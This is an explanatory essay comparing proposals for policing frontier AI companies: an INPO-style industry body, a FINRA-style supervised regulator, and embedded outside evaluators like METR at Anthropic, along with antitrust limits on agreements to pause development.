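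The federal government's main office for testing AI models, CAISI, cannot close a company and has lacked stable leadership. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Victor writes that AI's biggest problem may be that government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. This is a little too pessimistic, because the state and European laws already bind the largest developers. But none of these laws gives officials a power over frontier AI that is as familiar and regularly used as the NRC's power over reactors.

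### Three proposals for policing AI companies

Supporters of industry policing have drawn on INPO, the regulation of stockbrokers and the supervision of banks. Their proposals would give inspectors quite different powers:

| | An INPO for AI | A supervised self-regulatory body | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would inspect? | Experts from the industry, or hired by it | Staff of an industry-funded body, with help from federal agencies | Outside specialists working inside each company |
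| Who would see the findings? | Company executives, if it copied INPO | Undecided, with some findings probably classified | The public, except for redacted passages |
| What if a company failed? | Pressure from other companies | Fines, a suspended model or a ban on operating | Bad publicity |
| What about antitrust law? | Companies could share safety lessons but might break the law by agreeing to slow down | Congress could authorise joint rules | Companies need no agreement with competitors |

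### An INPO for AI

In January 2025, Simpson and colleagues drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and turned them into advice for AI industry groups and national regulators. Victor and Bhardwaj made more specific proposals in autumn 2026, after the break-ins.

Victor separates two jobs that people often group together as "regulation". The first is learning about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them, as INPO does. The second is imposing rules and punishing companies that break them. He would start with a small group of big companies working in the United States and add others later.

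Bhardwaj wants rival AI companies to evaluate one another's models before release and agree on abilities that no model should have. Independent auditors would check that the companies complied, and the state would be a "background enforcer".

Neither proposal explains in detail who would see the results. INPO keeps its grades secret, and the public can tolerate this partly because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant. If an AI body kept its grades secret too, the public would mostly be relying on the companies' word. A developer that disliked its grade could also leave the body without losing a licence, though it might be embarrassed.

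### A stockbrokers' regulator for AI

American stockbrokers belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can reject its rules. A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade. FINRA can fine or permanently ban members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

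In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models but would exempt less capable ones. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year. The White House reviewed a proposal along these lines, but the accord that companies signed in September did not create such a body.

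Thomas had published a more detailed plan in April. Congress would create a supervising agency and make membership compulsory for large developers. The Frontier Model Forum would become the rule-making body, with independent directors alongside one from each company. His plan would work as follows:

1. A new model scores above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
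2. The developer must run a further set of tests before releasing it.
3. If the results are bad, the developer must make the model safer or hold it back.
4. If the developer releases the model anyway, the body can suspend it and fine the company.
5. If the body does nothing, the government agency can sue.

This would fix INPO's dependence on goodwill, and the body could update its tests without waiting for Congress. But regulators funded by an industry can be lenient. FINRA, for example, has the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". Kahn cites a finding by SLCG Economic Consulting that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has similarly complained that some large firms find it cheaper to pay fines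 than to comply.

An AI body would have far fewer members to watch, which should make misconduct easier to spot, but each member would supply a much larger share of the body's money. Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral funders pay for writing the safety standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. They would also require companies to guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years at a time.

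Secrecy would be harder to manage than at FINRA, because a test might reveal how to use a model as a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing general ratings, giving the company its detailed results, and restricting the most dangerous findings to people with security clearance. They want these categories fixed at the start, because officials tend to classify more information over time if nobody has set limits.

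### Inspectors with desks in the building

Amodei's September 2026 plan borrows from banking, where government examiners sometimes work inside large banks. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

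In October six METR employees received offices, computers and access to internal tools at Anthropic, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Under the terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (roughly, "Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove passages in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much. Anthropic also withholds details of how it designs its models, partly because the evaluators may work for its competitors.

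These evaluators can see much more than the researchers who had only public documents to score the 2023 promises. They can also watch how a company trains and tests a model before release, the stage when the problems of 2026 began.

Redactions could still hide important findings. Anthropic also gave METR internal data for a separate project, which led to METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't judge the second without seeing what Anthropic removed.

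Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded METR's funder Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This connection is a reason to want more than one evaluator, but it is not evidence that METR has softened a report.

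The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That would be a small part of Accenture's income, but the managers responsible for the contract would still want to keep it. Some evaluators will also have less freedom than METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* (roughly, "Anthropic chooses METR to evaluate its Claude models") reports that the terms differ on whether evaluators need permission to publish.

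The banking comparison doesn't hold for penalties, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Amodei doesn't claim that evaluators are enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in an earlier essay he called for a government agency able to block dangerous models, and in November he included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

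### What antitrust law allows

Anthropic could invite METR, an outside evaluator, to review its work without consulting its competitors. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down AI development, both might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some deals between competitors, such as fixing prices or agreeing simply to produce less, as illegal without examining their effects. For other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If two developers promised each other to release nothing for six months, a court might treat the promise as automatically illegal, and their concern for safety probably wouldn't excuse it. They would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each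 set its own timetable.

An existing law on joint research only partly protects companies from antitrust rules, so Amodei accepts that some coordination would need the government's help, such as a waiver of those rules. FINRA's members can follow common standards because Congress authorised the arrangement, and Thomas wants Congress to authorise a similar one for AI.

The problem affects an older proposal called *Coordinated Pausing*. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. This would reduce the advantage of racing ahead, but the developers would still be agreeing with each other to stop work. In another version, the law requires each developer to test its models and pause if it finds dangerous abilities, so the companies would not need a private deal with their competitors.

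Antitrust law therefore makes it fairly easy for AI companies to share lessons but hard for them to agree to delay dangerous models, the promise that might cost them most. Waiving the law for such agreements is also risky, because companies could use the same meetings to agree to delay cheaper models. A government official would need to know what they had agreed.

### Does starting with industry bodies delay the law?

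Supporters of starting self-regulation early argue that companies can act while legislators are still debating. An industry body could hire experts, find out which tests work and give Congress something to copy. Bhardwaj adds that governments don't yet have the technical capacity or speed to oversee frontier AI alone. Kahn thinks a body like FINRA might be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

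Opponents fear that the body would remove the pressure for a law, and some supporters openly hope it will. An article in City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". The article presents this as a good reason for AI companies to start doing so. Under Segerson and Miceli's model, it is also a reason to expect them to promise less than a law would require.

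The historical cases give each side some support. The NRC relied on INPO's programme and issued its own training rule more than nine years late. The FDA never finished its 2001 proposal to require information about modified foods, and bills on DNA screening were still pending 17 years after the main companies agreed to screen. But government rules came to cover most of what chemical companies were expected to do under Responsible Care, and Cambridge turned the NIH guidelines into law within eight months. The state AI laws also followed the companies' promises fairly quickly, although they mostly require what the companies had already offered.

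We can't know how soon the late rules would have arrived if the industries had done nothing, but in several cases people outside the industry forced the change. A court did so over the NRC's training rule, and the Cambridge council did so over recombinant DNA. Where nobody had the power or interest to do this, voluntary arrangements could continue for decades.

This is a good reason to set a date in advance. Hassabis would make testing compulsory once it had been "shown to be effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide or by when. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code, as saying that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Congress could give companies a reason to follow such a roadmap by granting an antitrust exemption for two years and renewing it only if the tests had become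 compulsory.
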